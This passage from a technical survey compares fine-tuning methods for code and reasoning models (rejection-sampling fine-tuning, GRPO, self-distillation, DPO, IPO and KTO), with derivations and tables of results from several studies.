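The table covers three prompts with pass rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.02, each sampled 20 times. Its last four rows give the factor by which each method multiplies the gradient of the pass rate.

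| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Expected correct programs | 18 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Share of the training data | 74% | 25% | 2% |
| Chance of at least one correct program | about 100% | 99.9% | 33% |
| Factor with equal weight per program | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Factor with equal weight per prompt | 1.1 | 3.3 | 16.6 |
| Factor for the exact logarithm | 1.1 | 3.3 | 50 |
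| Factor for GRPO (idealised) | 3.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 |

The easiest prompt supplies 74% of the data, although the model has the least left to learn from it, while the hardest has only a 33% chance of supplying any. Weighting prompts equally favours the hardest prompt on average, but only a third as strongly as the exact logarithm would, because two times out of three there is no correct program for that prompt to train on.

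More sampling on hard prompts reduces this problem. Davis and Recht describe a version that keeps sampling until it has a set number of correct programs, which removes the shrinkage. For the hard prompt, this takes about 50 samples per correct program. *SERA* (2026) keeps the total number of samples fixed and moves some from easy prompts to hard ones.

It is less clear whether the logarithm is the better objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues for it because ordinary classifiers also maximise the logarithm of the probability of a correct answer. On mathematics problems, the paper's method needed up to 20 times fewer samples than GRPO at test time. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the logarithm. A sufficiently flexible model would reach a pass rate of 1 on every prompt with any of these objectives, so the choice matters only for how training gets there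 and which prompts it favours when raising the pass rate on some lowers it on others.

Giving hard prompts extra weight is also risky for code because the programs accepted for them are more likely to be false positives, meaning wrong programs that pass the tests. If the tests accept 1% of wrong programs, about one in three accepted programs for the hard prompt is wrong, compared with one in 900 for the easy prompt.

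### A controlled comparison with GRPO

GRPO's advantage over RFT could come from its objective or from the data it learns from. GRPO ignores prompts whose samples all pass or all fail, so it effectively selects prompts of intermediate difficulty. If this selection explains the advantage, RFT should perform as well as GRPO when trained on similarly selected prompts.

Starting in September 2026, Chaudhry tested this on counting problems rather than code, using Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. In each problem, the model has to filter and transform a range of whole numbers in a few steps and give a single number as the answer. For example, one problem is to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones, keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse their digits and find the median, which is 652. The model reasons in ordinary text, and the verifier checks only the final number.

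Chaudhry compared the two methods on three sets of prompts, with three random seeds for each combination. The easy set had 100 prompts that the starting model solved at least six times out of eight. The mixed set had 33 easy prompts, 33 medium ones and 34 hard ones, where hard means solved at most once in eight tries. The curated set had the 73 prompts from the mixed set that the model solved between one and seven times, the ones that would give GRPO a signal.

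For RFT, the starting model wrote 192 responses per prompt, and training used every correct one after removing exact duplicates. GRPO sampled eight responses per prompt from the current model at each of 300 steps. On the easy and mixed sets, each method sampled 19,200 responses in total. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for each RFT version but only a single published recipe for GRPO, so poor tuning of RFT is unlikely to explain the result.

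The scores below are accuracy on 300 new problems, with the model always picking its most likely next token. The starting model scored 67.3%.

| Training prompts | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

GRPO did better than RFT on every set, and RFT hardly improved on the starting model. Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed and curated sets came from hard problems. On the 100 hard test problems, the starting model scored 29.0%, the RFT models between 23.3% and 29.7%, and the GRPO models between 40.7% and 58.0%.

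The imbalance from the three-prompt example probably explains part of this. Hard prompts made up 34% of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of its 7,961 correct responses, or 7%. Chaudhry did not cap the number of responses per prompt and notes that doing so might have narrowed the gap.

Curating the prompts did not help. RFT scored 2.7 points lower on the curated set than on the mixed one, although Chaudhry had predicted before any training that curation would make up most of GRPO's lead. The drop is about as large as the change in score when the same model is evaluated on a different machine (up to 2.3 points), so it does not show that curation hurts performance.

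Sampling from the latest model helped somewhat. Iterated RFT did this in each of three rounds, drawing 64 responses per curated prompt, and reached 70.1%. This closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30%, though the gain is close to the machine-to-machine variation. GRPO's remaining lead could come from learning from failures, refreshing its samples 300 times instead of three, a higher learning rate or more samples on the curated set. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

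On problems longer than those in training, GRPO led by 3.0 to 8.3 points. However, 20% to 55% of its responses hit the length limit and counted as wrong, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion from these results.

### Studies in which RFT keeps up

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, by contrast, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that RAFT, which trains only on correct samples, was competitive with GRPO and PPO. They attributed GRPO's main advantage to discarding prompts on which every response fails. As Chaudhry points out, they sampled from the current model at every iteration and drew on about 860,000 problems, whereas Chaudhry's single-round RFT reused one set of samples from at most 100 prompts. The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that filtered fine-tuning needs fresh samples, many prompts or both.

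A comparison that includes code supports the importance of using many prompts. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) used RFT and GRPO as baselines, with 15,000 training questions and four responses to each. After training on Codeforces contest problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 50.9% with RFT and 52.2% with GRPO on new Codeforces problems. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, it scored 68.0% with RFT and 62.6% with GRPO. With a second model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, RFT did better on both benchmarks. RFT sampled responses in a single round, so fresh samples were not essential to these results. However, GRPO made only one pass over the questions, and longer training might have helped it more.

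He and colleagues also found that imitating an RL-trained model can recover most of the gain from RL. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 41% to about 91%. SFT on 8,000 unfiltered responses from the GRPO-trained model brought the original model to 88%, while SFT on the original model's own correct responses brought it only to 55%. These results suggest that RFT is limited mainly by the quality of the examples the starting model produces, rather than by the SFT loss itself.

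### What the filter adds

When Chaudhry's RFT models sampled their answers instead of always picking the most likely token, their accuracy did rise, from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. But a control version of GRPO that rewarded any clearly stated final answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%. Some of RFT's gain may therefore come from neater responses, which have little to do with correctness.

A method that Apple researchers published in April 2026 raises the same question for code. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, trained models on their own programs without running any of them. They took about 10,000 contest problems, sampled one response to each, removed only empty responses and one-line stubs, and ran SFT on the rest. All six models improved on the LiveCodeBench v6 problems, which date from February to May 2025:

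| Model | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@5 before | pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% | 55.3% | 53.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 68.2% | 76.7% | 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1% | 74.4% | 86.1% | 88.0% |

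The gains were largest on harder problems. Qwen3-30B-Instruct went from 18.3% to 33.6% on the hard ones.

Zhang and colleagues propose an explanation based on how models sample. A temperature $T$ turns each token's probability $p$ into a value proportional to $p^{1/T}$, so a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal. Truncation then removes the least likely tokens. Some positions in a program are "forks", where several tokens could lead to a correct solution. In the odd-numbers problem, the function could begin with a loop, a list comprehension or a slice. Other positions are "locks", where only one token is correct, such as `1` after `x % 2 ==` in a test for odd numbers. A high temperature helps the model explore at forks but causes mistakes at locks, while a low temperature reduces those mistakes but limits exploration.

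Training can treat locks and forks differently. The training samples contain only tokens that survived truncation, so SFT moves probability away from the discarded ones. At a lock, one or a few tokens survive and take nearly all the probability. At a fork, several survive, and a high training temperature makes their probabilities more equal. The trained model can then use a higher temperature with fewer mistakes at locks.

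Better sampling settings alone did not produce the gain. Across a range of temperatures, the best pass@1 for the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct was 43.5%, 11.8 points below the trained model. Zhang and colleagues also sampled training data at a temperature of 2 with no truncation, and about 62% of the responses contained no usable code. Training on these mostly unusable responses still raised pass@1 from 42.4% to 48.1%, as long as they used truncation at evaluation, so the model can hardly have learned this from correct solutions.

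Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, found that training on unfiltered samples can also do harm. They sampled solutions from Qwen3-4B at a temperature of 0.8 and trained the model on them with and without a filter. Training without the filter lowered its scores on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems. The filter relied on the model's own judgements instead of tests. The model judged whether the question could be reconstructed from the solution, whether the solution's facts and logic were sound, and whether it was correct. A solution had to pass five judgements of each kind. With eight candidate solutions per question, filtered training raised the two scores from 45.1% to 49.0% and from 37.5% to 41.9%.

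The different sampling settings may explain why one study found gains from unfiltered data and the other found losses. In a set of runs without truncation, Zhang and colleagues got the best results when the product of the training and evaluation temperatures was about 1.2. Lee and Liang's training temperature was well below that. The studies also used different versions of Qwen3-4B, so this explanation remains a guess.

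The APPS experiment in *The Verifier is the Curriculum* showed that the filter does help when everything else stays the same. Correct examples and changes to the token probabilities seem to be separate sources of improvement, and RFT normally combines them. An RFT experiment therefore needs an unfiltered control, sampled with the same settings, to show how much the tests contributed.

### Repeated rounds and pass@k

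If one round improves the model, the next should start with more correct programs, including some for prompts that had none before, so the gains could in principle build on each other. Strozzi (2026) tested this with small string-processing programs in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*. Each task shows the model two input-output examples, such as a name and a reformatted version of it. The model must write a program, in a small special-purpose language, that also works on hidden examples. The verifier is exact, and no larger model is involved.

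Strozzi started with a version of Qwen3-4B already fine-tuned on this task and trained it for two STaR-style rounds, each using only the correct programs from that round. He ran the whole process four times. On the easier tasks, pass@8 rose by an average of 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On the harder ones, it rose by 5.1 and then 2.8. The gains were smaller in the second round in all four runs.

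With more samples per task, the original model overtook the trained one. In the run that Strozzi reports in most detail, the scores were:

| | Easier tasks, pass@8 | Easier tasks, pass@64 | Harder tasks, pass@8 | Harder tasks, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The starting model was ahead at 64 samples in all four runs and on both sets of tasks. Training had made some solutions more common but others so rare that 64 tries no longer found them. Strozzi calls this amplification, as opposed to compounding, where each round would extend what the model can solve. The study covers only one model, one small language and two rounds, and results on the harder tasks in particular might have kept improving with more rounds.

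Over the same rounds, the average number of different correct programs per solved task in the training data rose from 2.79 to 4.05. The variety of the collected programs can therefore rise while coverage falls, so detecting narrowing requires measuring pass@k with a large $k$ on new problems.

Chaudhry's counting experiment gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. With 64 tries, the starting model solved 98.0% of 100 test problems, single-round RFT models solved 94.0% to 96.3%, and GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%. These differences are small enough to be chance. The GRPO models also scored below the starting model, so a fall at large $k$ is not specific to RFT. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same crossover in models trained with RL on mathematics and code. By contrast, Strozzi cites ProRL, a much longer RL run with measures to maintain exploration, which solved some problems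 that its starting model never did.

Training only on successes may be part of the cause. Chaudhry cites an experiment by Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), who split the RL signal in two. Reinforcing correct samples alone raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at larger $k$, while penalising incorrect samples alone often matched GRPO. This is expected without a baseline, because RFT makes the correct programs it samples more likely and everything else less likely, including correct programs it did not sample.

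The results for simple self-distillation look more encouraging, because pass@5 rose by more than pass@1 in all four Qwen models. But five tries are too few to show whether the gain would hold with more, since Strozzi's trained model also looked better at eight tries and fell behind only after that.

The loss at large $k$ matters little to a user who wants one good program, but it matters more to a developer planning another round of RFT, because a prompt can contribute training examples only if at least one sample passes.

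### Learning from failed attempts

RFT discards failed programs, even though nearly all attempts at hard prompts fail. *Self-Distillation Zero* uses these failures in a two-phase method that has the model revise its own attempts.

In the first phase, the model answers each of 10,000 questions once, and the verifier checks the answer. The model then receives a one-sentence instruction to start over if the answer was wrong, or to rephrase the solution if it was correct. It writes three revisions of every attempt, and the developer keeps only the correct revisions, up to a total of 6,000 examples.

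SFT then uses each example in two ways. In one, the model is given the question, the failed first attempt and the added sentence, and learns to write the revision. In the other, it is given only the question and learns to write the failed attempt, the added sentence and the revision. This teaches the model to find and correct its mistakes, but it also makes responses much longer. On one mathematics benchmark, the average length rose from 3,708 to 8,458 tokens.

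The second phase aims to make the model write the better answer directly. A frozen copy of the model from the first phase acts as the reviser. For each of 9,000 new questions, the model in training writes a response $y$, and the verifier marks it right or wrong. The reviser sees the question, the full response and the matching sentence $P_r$, and then goes through the same response again, giving its own probabilities for the token at each position. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

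$$\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{reviser}}(\cdot \mid x, y, P_r, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. The reviser's input includes how the response ends, so its predictions can disagree with the tokens that led to the mistake. He and colleagues found that most of the disagreement in wrong responses fell on a small share of the tokens, while in correct ones it was spread more evenly. This turns one pass-or-fail result into feedback on individual tokens, which GRPO does not provide and PPO needs a critic to provide. However, this phase samples from the model as it changes, so it is closer to an online RL loop than to RFT on a fixed file.

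The table shows the results on code. Its LiveCodeBench scores cannot be compared with those in the previous table because the two studies report very different starting scores for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Codeforces | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, LiveCodeBench | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Codeforces | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.0% | 61.8% | 31.7% | 32.4% |
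| RFT | 50.9% | 68.0% | 39.2% | 49.4% |
| GRPO | 52.2% | 62.6% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| First phase only | 52.7% | 74.4% | 42.8% | 59.6% |
| Both phases | 56.1% | 82.6% | 43.5% | 57.8% |

The first phase, which is still SFT on filtered samples, beat RFT in every column and supplied most of the gain for Olmo. For Qwen, the second phase added another 3.4 and 8.2 points and shortened responses again, to 3,518 tokens on the mathematics benchmark. Without the first phase, it raised Qwen's average over eight mathematics and code benchmarks only from 49.8% to 51.4%, compared with 60.3% for the full method, because the untrained model was poor at revising its answers.

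Filtering remained important. In a separate test on the Countdown puzzle, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 63.0% after SFT on correct revisions, 55.2% after SFT on its correct first attempts, and 52.9% after SFT on unfiltered revisions.

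## Direct preference optimisation

DPO also trains on the failed programs that RFT discards. For each preference pair, training raises the probability of the chosen program $y_w$ relative to that of the rejected program $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser"). Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO's loss from the KL-penalised objective that PPO maximises, and the derivation shows what DPO assumes about its data.

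### From the RL objective to a loss on pairs

Suppose for now that the reward $r$ is known and that the policy can be any distribution over programs. For one prompt, the objective is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the policy's own programs. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a quantity to minimise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\right) - \log Z(x)$$

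where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. It does not depend on the policy, so only the KL divergence matters, which is smallest when the policy equals $\pi^*$.

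The best policy therefore multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then normalises them. For example, Codex's pass rate on the odd-numbers problem is 0.17. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of passing by 2.7, which raises the pass rate to 0.36. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000 and the pass rate exceeds 0.999. The passing programs keep their relative probabilities, so in this ideal solution the model would still write the same variety of correct programs.

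The formula is no use for computing the policy directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible program. DPO avoids the sum by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The next step needs a link between rewards and preferences. Rafailov and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, in which the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

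$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Both programs answer the same prompt, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both rewards and cancels in the subtraction. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. DPO replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$. Each reward then becomes $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$, and DPO makes the recorded preferences as likely as possible by minimising

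$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\right)\right]$$

The cancelled term contained no information about the policy, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best policy.

For each pair of programs, the trainer needs only four log-probabilities, one from the policy and one from the reference model for each program.

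### The implicit reward and the role of beta

The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ is the implicit reward. It is positive for programs that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. The margin, $m$, is the chosen program's implicit reward minus the rejected program's, and the loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$.

One possible pair from the ten attempts at the odd-numbers problem has the correct program A as the chosen one and program E, which doesn't check for odd numbers, as the rejected one. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If training raises A's log-probability by 2 and lowers E's by 3, A becomes about 7 times as likely as before and E about a twentieth as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are then 0.2 and −0.3, the margin is 0.5, and the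 loss is 0.474.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, which is 5. Lowering A's log-probability by 1 and E's by 6 would give the same loss of 0.474, so DPO can make a correct program less likely.

The gradient shows how hard each pair pulls on the model:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sigma(-m)\,\left(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right)\right]$$

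A training step moves against this gradient, so the first term in the inner bracket is an SFT step on the chosen program, and the second is the reverse of an SFT step on the rejected one. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the margin grows:

| Gap in log-probability change | Margin at $\beta = 0.1$ | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
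| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly or barely separates. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one without this weight. On a summarisation task, the model trained with unlikelihood produced long runs of the word "when". But the weight is a disadvantage when labels are wrong. A pair in which the correct program is marked as rejected tends to be hard to fit, so its weight stays high while the weights of correctly labelled pairs shrink.

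In the original objective, $\beta$ scales the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the loss it multiplies the gap, and *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes it as controlling how strongly training encourages the policy to leave the reference model to satisfy the preferences. At $\beta = 0.1$, a pair's weight falls to 0.1 once the gap reaches 22, while at $\beta = 0.5$ a gap of 4.4 is enough. A larger $\beta$ thus keeps the policy closer to where it began. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

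Some researchers hope that the implicit reward can also rank programs more finely than tests do. *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (Miao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compares two wrong programs for a problem whose correct output is 0 if the digits of the smallest number in a list add up to an odd number, and 1 otherwise. The first program adds up the digits but swaps the two answers. The second checks only whether the smallest number itself is odd. A fixed reward scale gives both programs the same score, but the trained model's implicit reward is 1.05 higher for the first.

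The first program looks closer to a correct solution, but it gives the wrong answer on every input, whereas the second is sometimes right by luck. In the other example, the two programs return the same value for every input, yet their implicit rewards differ by 0.74, which can only reflect how the code is written. The implicit reward seems to measure resemblance to the chosen programs at least as much as correctness.

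### What a pass-or-fail test does to the method

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that one response beats another depends on how much better it is, so a slightly better response sometimes loses. With a verifier, a passing program always beats a failing one. If passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, the formula for $\pi^*$ gives an ideal margin of exactly 1, which at $\beta = 0.1$ is a gap of 10 in log-probability. At that margin, Bradley–Terry predicts that the passing program wins 73% of comparisons. Because it actually wins 100%, the loss keeps falling past a margin of 1, however large the margin grows.

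Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one response always wins, the best policy under DPO gives the other a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. The KL penalty that $\beta$ is supposed to control then no longer restrains the policy. The same can happen with human preferences, because a pair judged only once looks like a certain preference even if one person in five would disagree.

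In RL, a learned reward model usually underfits such data, so its scores stay finite and the penalty still has an effect. PPO with a verifier has a finite reward by construction. DPO has neither safeguard, so in practice stopping training early is what restrains the model. Miao and colleagues, for example, made a single pass over their pairs.

A test also limits which pairs exist. If $k$ of $n$ programs pass, they form $k(n-k)$ pairs, and there are none when $k$ is 0 or $n$. Two passing programs are tied, as are two failing ones. The table shows what this means for the three prompts from the discussion of RFT, with eight programs sampled for each:

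| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Chance that all eight pass | 43% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Chance that all eight fail | about 0% | 6% | 85% |
| Chance of at least one pair | 57% | 94% | 15% |

Like GRPO, DPO thus learns mostly from prompts of intermediate difficulty. Dropping the prompts that the model always solves does little harm, since their pass rate can hardly rise, but dropping those it never solves is a greater loss. The only way to recover these unsolved prompts without programs from another source is to sample more.

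A graded reward allows more preference pairs than a pass-or-fail test. *RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) sampled 16 responses to each chat prompt, scored them with a reward model, and kept every pair whose scores differed by more than a threshold. All 120 possible pairs are candidates, even if every response is good. With a pass-or-fail test, 16 programs form at most 64 pairs, and often far fewer. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls the restriction to preference data DPO's main downside, since policy-gradient methods can use a verifier's reward directly.

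### IPO, KTO and iterative DPO

Three variants each change one part of this method. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, changes the loss so that the margin has a target. If $h$ is the gap in log-probability change, the IPO loss is

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the target gap is 5, the same as in the worked example, so IPO would stop there and penalise any further widening. This limit holds even when one program always wins. However, IPO can also stop too soon. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than the target gap, a policy with zero IPO loss still favours that response.

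KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) removes the need for pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on a theory of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Every program carries its own label, good or bad. Let $u$ be the change in a program's log-probability from the reference model, and $z_0$ an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved. The loss is

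$$\lambda_D\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(u - z_0))\right] \text{ for a good program}, \qquad \lambda_U\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - u))\right] \text{ for a bad one}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for unequal numbers of passing and failing programs. Ethayarajh and colleagues would set $\lambda_U$ to 1 and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15 if there were ten failing programs for every passing one. KTO can therefore use the failures from a prompt that the model never solves, although they don't show what a correct program looks like. Unlike DPO's gradient, KTO's shrinks towards zero when the policy strongly contradicts a label. This protects against false positives but may also prevent the model from learning from hard, correct examples.

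KTO and DPO have performed about equally on code. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on chat data, KTO raised its HumanEval score from 30.1% to 30.9%, a gain of about one problem, and DPO left it unchanged. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) applied both methods to the same pool of tested programs. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, none of the seven pass rates differed by more than 1.2 points, so KTO's ability to use unpaired programs made little difference there.

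In iterative DPO, the model trained in one round writes new programs for the prompts, the verifier labels them, and the next round trains on the resulting pairs. *RS-DPO* is in effect a single round of this. Repeating it keeps the pairs close to the mistakes the model currently makes, and it can produce pairs for prompts that had none before. If a round raised the hard prompt's pass rate from 0.02 to 0.1, the chance of finding a pair among eight programs would rise from 15% to 57%. Developers often make the latest model the new reference model as well, so the policy can drift further from the original with each round.

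### DPO against RFT on the same programs

Miao and colleagues tested whether training on rejected programs as well as chosen ones works better than training on the chosen ones alone. They collected problems and tests from sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces, and had each model write eight responses per problem. For each problem with both passing and failing responses, they picked one of each at random, which gave about 3,000 pairs. They used the pairs for DPO, with $\beta = 0.1$, and the passing responses alone for RFT. Both methods used the same learning rate and batch size, and a single pass over the data.

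The table shows pass@1 for three models of about 7 billion parameters. MBPP+ and HumanEval+ contain many more tests per problem than MBPP and HumanEval. The rows for swapped pairs come from a second experiment, in which CodeQwen and DeepSeek-Coder each trained on the pairs the other had generated.

| | MBPP | MBPP+ | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CodeQwen1.5 7B** | 78.3% | 66.7% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
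| RFT | 76.7% | 66.7% | 79.3% | 73.8% |
| DPO | 80.4% | 68.8% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| DPO, swapped pairs | 79.9% | 68.3% | 86.0% | 79.9% |
| **DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B** | 74.3% | 65.1% | 76.8% | 70.7% |
| RFT | 71.7% | 63.5% | 76.8% | 70.1% |
| DPO | 76.5% | 67.7% | 78.7% | 73.2% |
| DPO, swapped pairs | 73.5% | 64.0% | 77.4% | 69.5% |
| **CodeLlama-Instruct 7B** | 54.8% | 45.8% | 39.0% | 32.3% |
| RFT | 55.6% | 45.5% | 36.0% | 30.5% |
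| DPO | 57.1% | 46.6% | 42.7% | 34.8% |

DPO on preference pairs made from a model's own outputs raised all twelve scores. CodeQwen gained the most, solving eight more of HumanEval's 164 problems. By Miao and colleagues' own figures, RFT lowered nine of the twelve scores, left two unchanged and raised one, though they write that it also helped, only less than DPO.

Miao and colleagues tested a weak version of RFT, which used one correct program per problem and was not tuned separately. RFT improved code scores in *Self-Distillation Zero*, which used far more data, and SFT achieved most of the gain in the CodeDPO experiment. The comparison by Miao and colleagues therefore shows that training on 3,000 preference pairs can help when training on 3,000 correct programs does not, but it does not show that RFT fails on code.

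The format of the programs may explain part of the difference, though Miao and colleagues did not test this. LeetCode solutions wrap the answer in a class, while HumanEval asks for a plain function. SFT trains the model to reproduce the wrapper along with the solution. In a DPO pair, both programs have the wrapper, so its contribution to the gradient largely cancels, leaving a signal closer to the difference between correct and incorrect code.

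### Pairs from another model

The swapped pairs in the table are off-policy data. CodeQwen still improved when trained on DeepSeek-Coder's pairs, though by less than on its own. DeepSeek-Coder got worse on three of four scores when trained on CodeQwen's pairs, by about a point each. On HumanEval+ that is two problems, so the harm is small and may be partly chance. The drop is still notable because CodeQwen was the stronger model, and one might have expected copying its programs to help.

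One likely reason is that a rejected program is most informative when the policy would have written it. Lowering the probability of another model's mistakes does little to correct the policy's own. If both programs are already unlikely under the policy, training can also reduce the loss through changes unrelated to the programs it normally writes.

Khaki and colleagues found a similar pattern in chat. Llama-2-7B did better when trained on the best and worst of 16 of its own responses than on the same number of pairs from the original datasets, whose responses came from people or other models. Pairing the best response with a random one instead of the worst gave worse results, and on one benchmark it left the model below its starting score, probably because the random response was often good.

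Off-policy pairs can still improve a model, as CodeDPO's did. When the model that generated the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first running SFT on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference model. Training then starts from a policy that assigns the chosen programs reasonably high probability.

### Preferences that tests do not capture

Two programs can pass the same tests and still differ in speed, safety or readability. A developer who measures such a property can rank correct programs, so even a prompt that the model always solves can provide preference pairs. These rankings are closer than pass/fail results to the graded preferences that DPO was built for.

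*Aligning with Human Coding Preferences for Improving Code Generation* (Yin, Ni and Yang, 2026) compares SFT and DPO on six properties of code, divided into two groups. The first group is correctness, security and code smells (signs of poor structure that a checking tool can detect). A program can fully satisfy these criteria, and a tool can confirm that it does. The second group is speed, complexity and length, for which a better program may always exist that nobody has found.

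A small example shows why it might matter whether preferences are about correctness or speed. Suppose a prompt has three possible programs with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the data contain one pair that prefers the first to the second. SFT on the chosen program has zero loss only when the first has probability 1. DPO's loss reaches zero as soon as the second has probability 0, even if the first falls to 0.2 and the third rises to 0.8. If the pair was about correctness and the third program is wrong, this is bad. If the pair was about speed, the third may be faster than anything in the data. Yin and colleagues therefore predicted that SFT alone would suffice for correctness, and that SFT followed by DPO would be best for speed.

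They built the pairs from 4,500 APPS problems, using solutions written by people and by three models with 32 to 34 billion parameters. For speed, they counted the processor instructions each correct solution used and paired the solutions with the lowest and highest counts. For complexity, they used the number of independent paths through the code, and for length, the number of tokens. For security, they added vulnerabilities to solutions and paired the safe and unsafe versions. They trained six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 500 other problems, except for security, which has its own benchmark.

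The results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, are typical. The last four rows cover only programs that pass the tests. Of these rows, the ones for speed, complexity and length show the share of programs that beat a baseline solution from APPS.

| | Original | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (pass@5) | 20.8% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 25.8% |
| Secure programs | 70.2% | 86.8% | 71.9% | 86.4% |
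| Free of code smells | 82.1% | 94.8% | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Faster than baseline | 80.8% | 84.5% | 78.0% | 85.9% |
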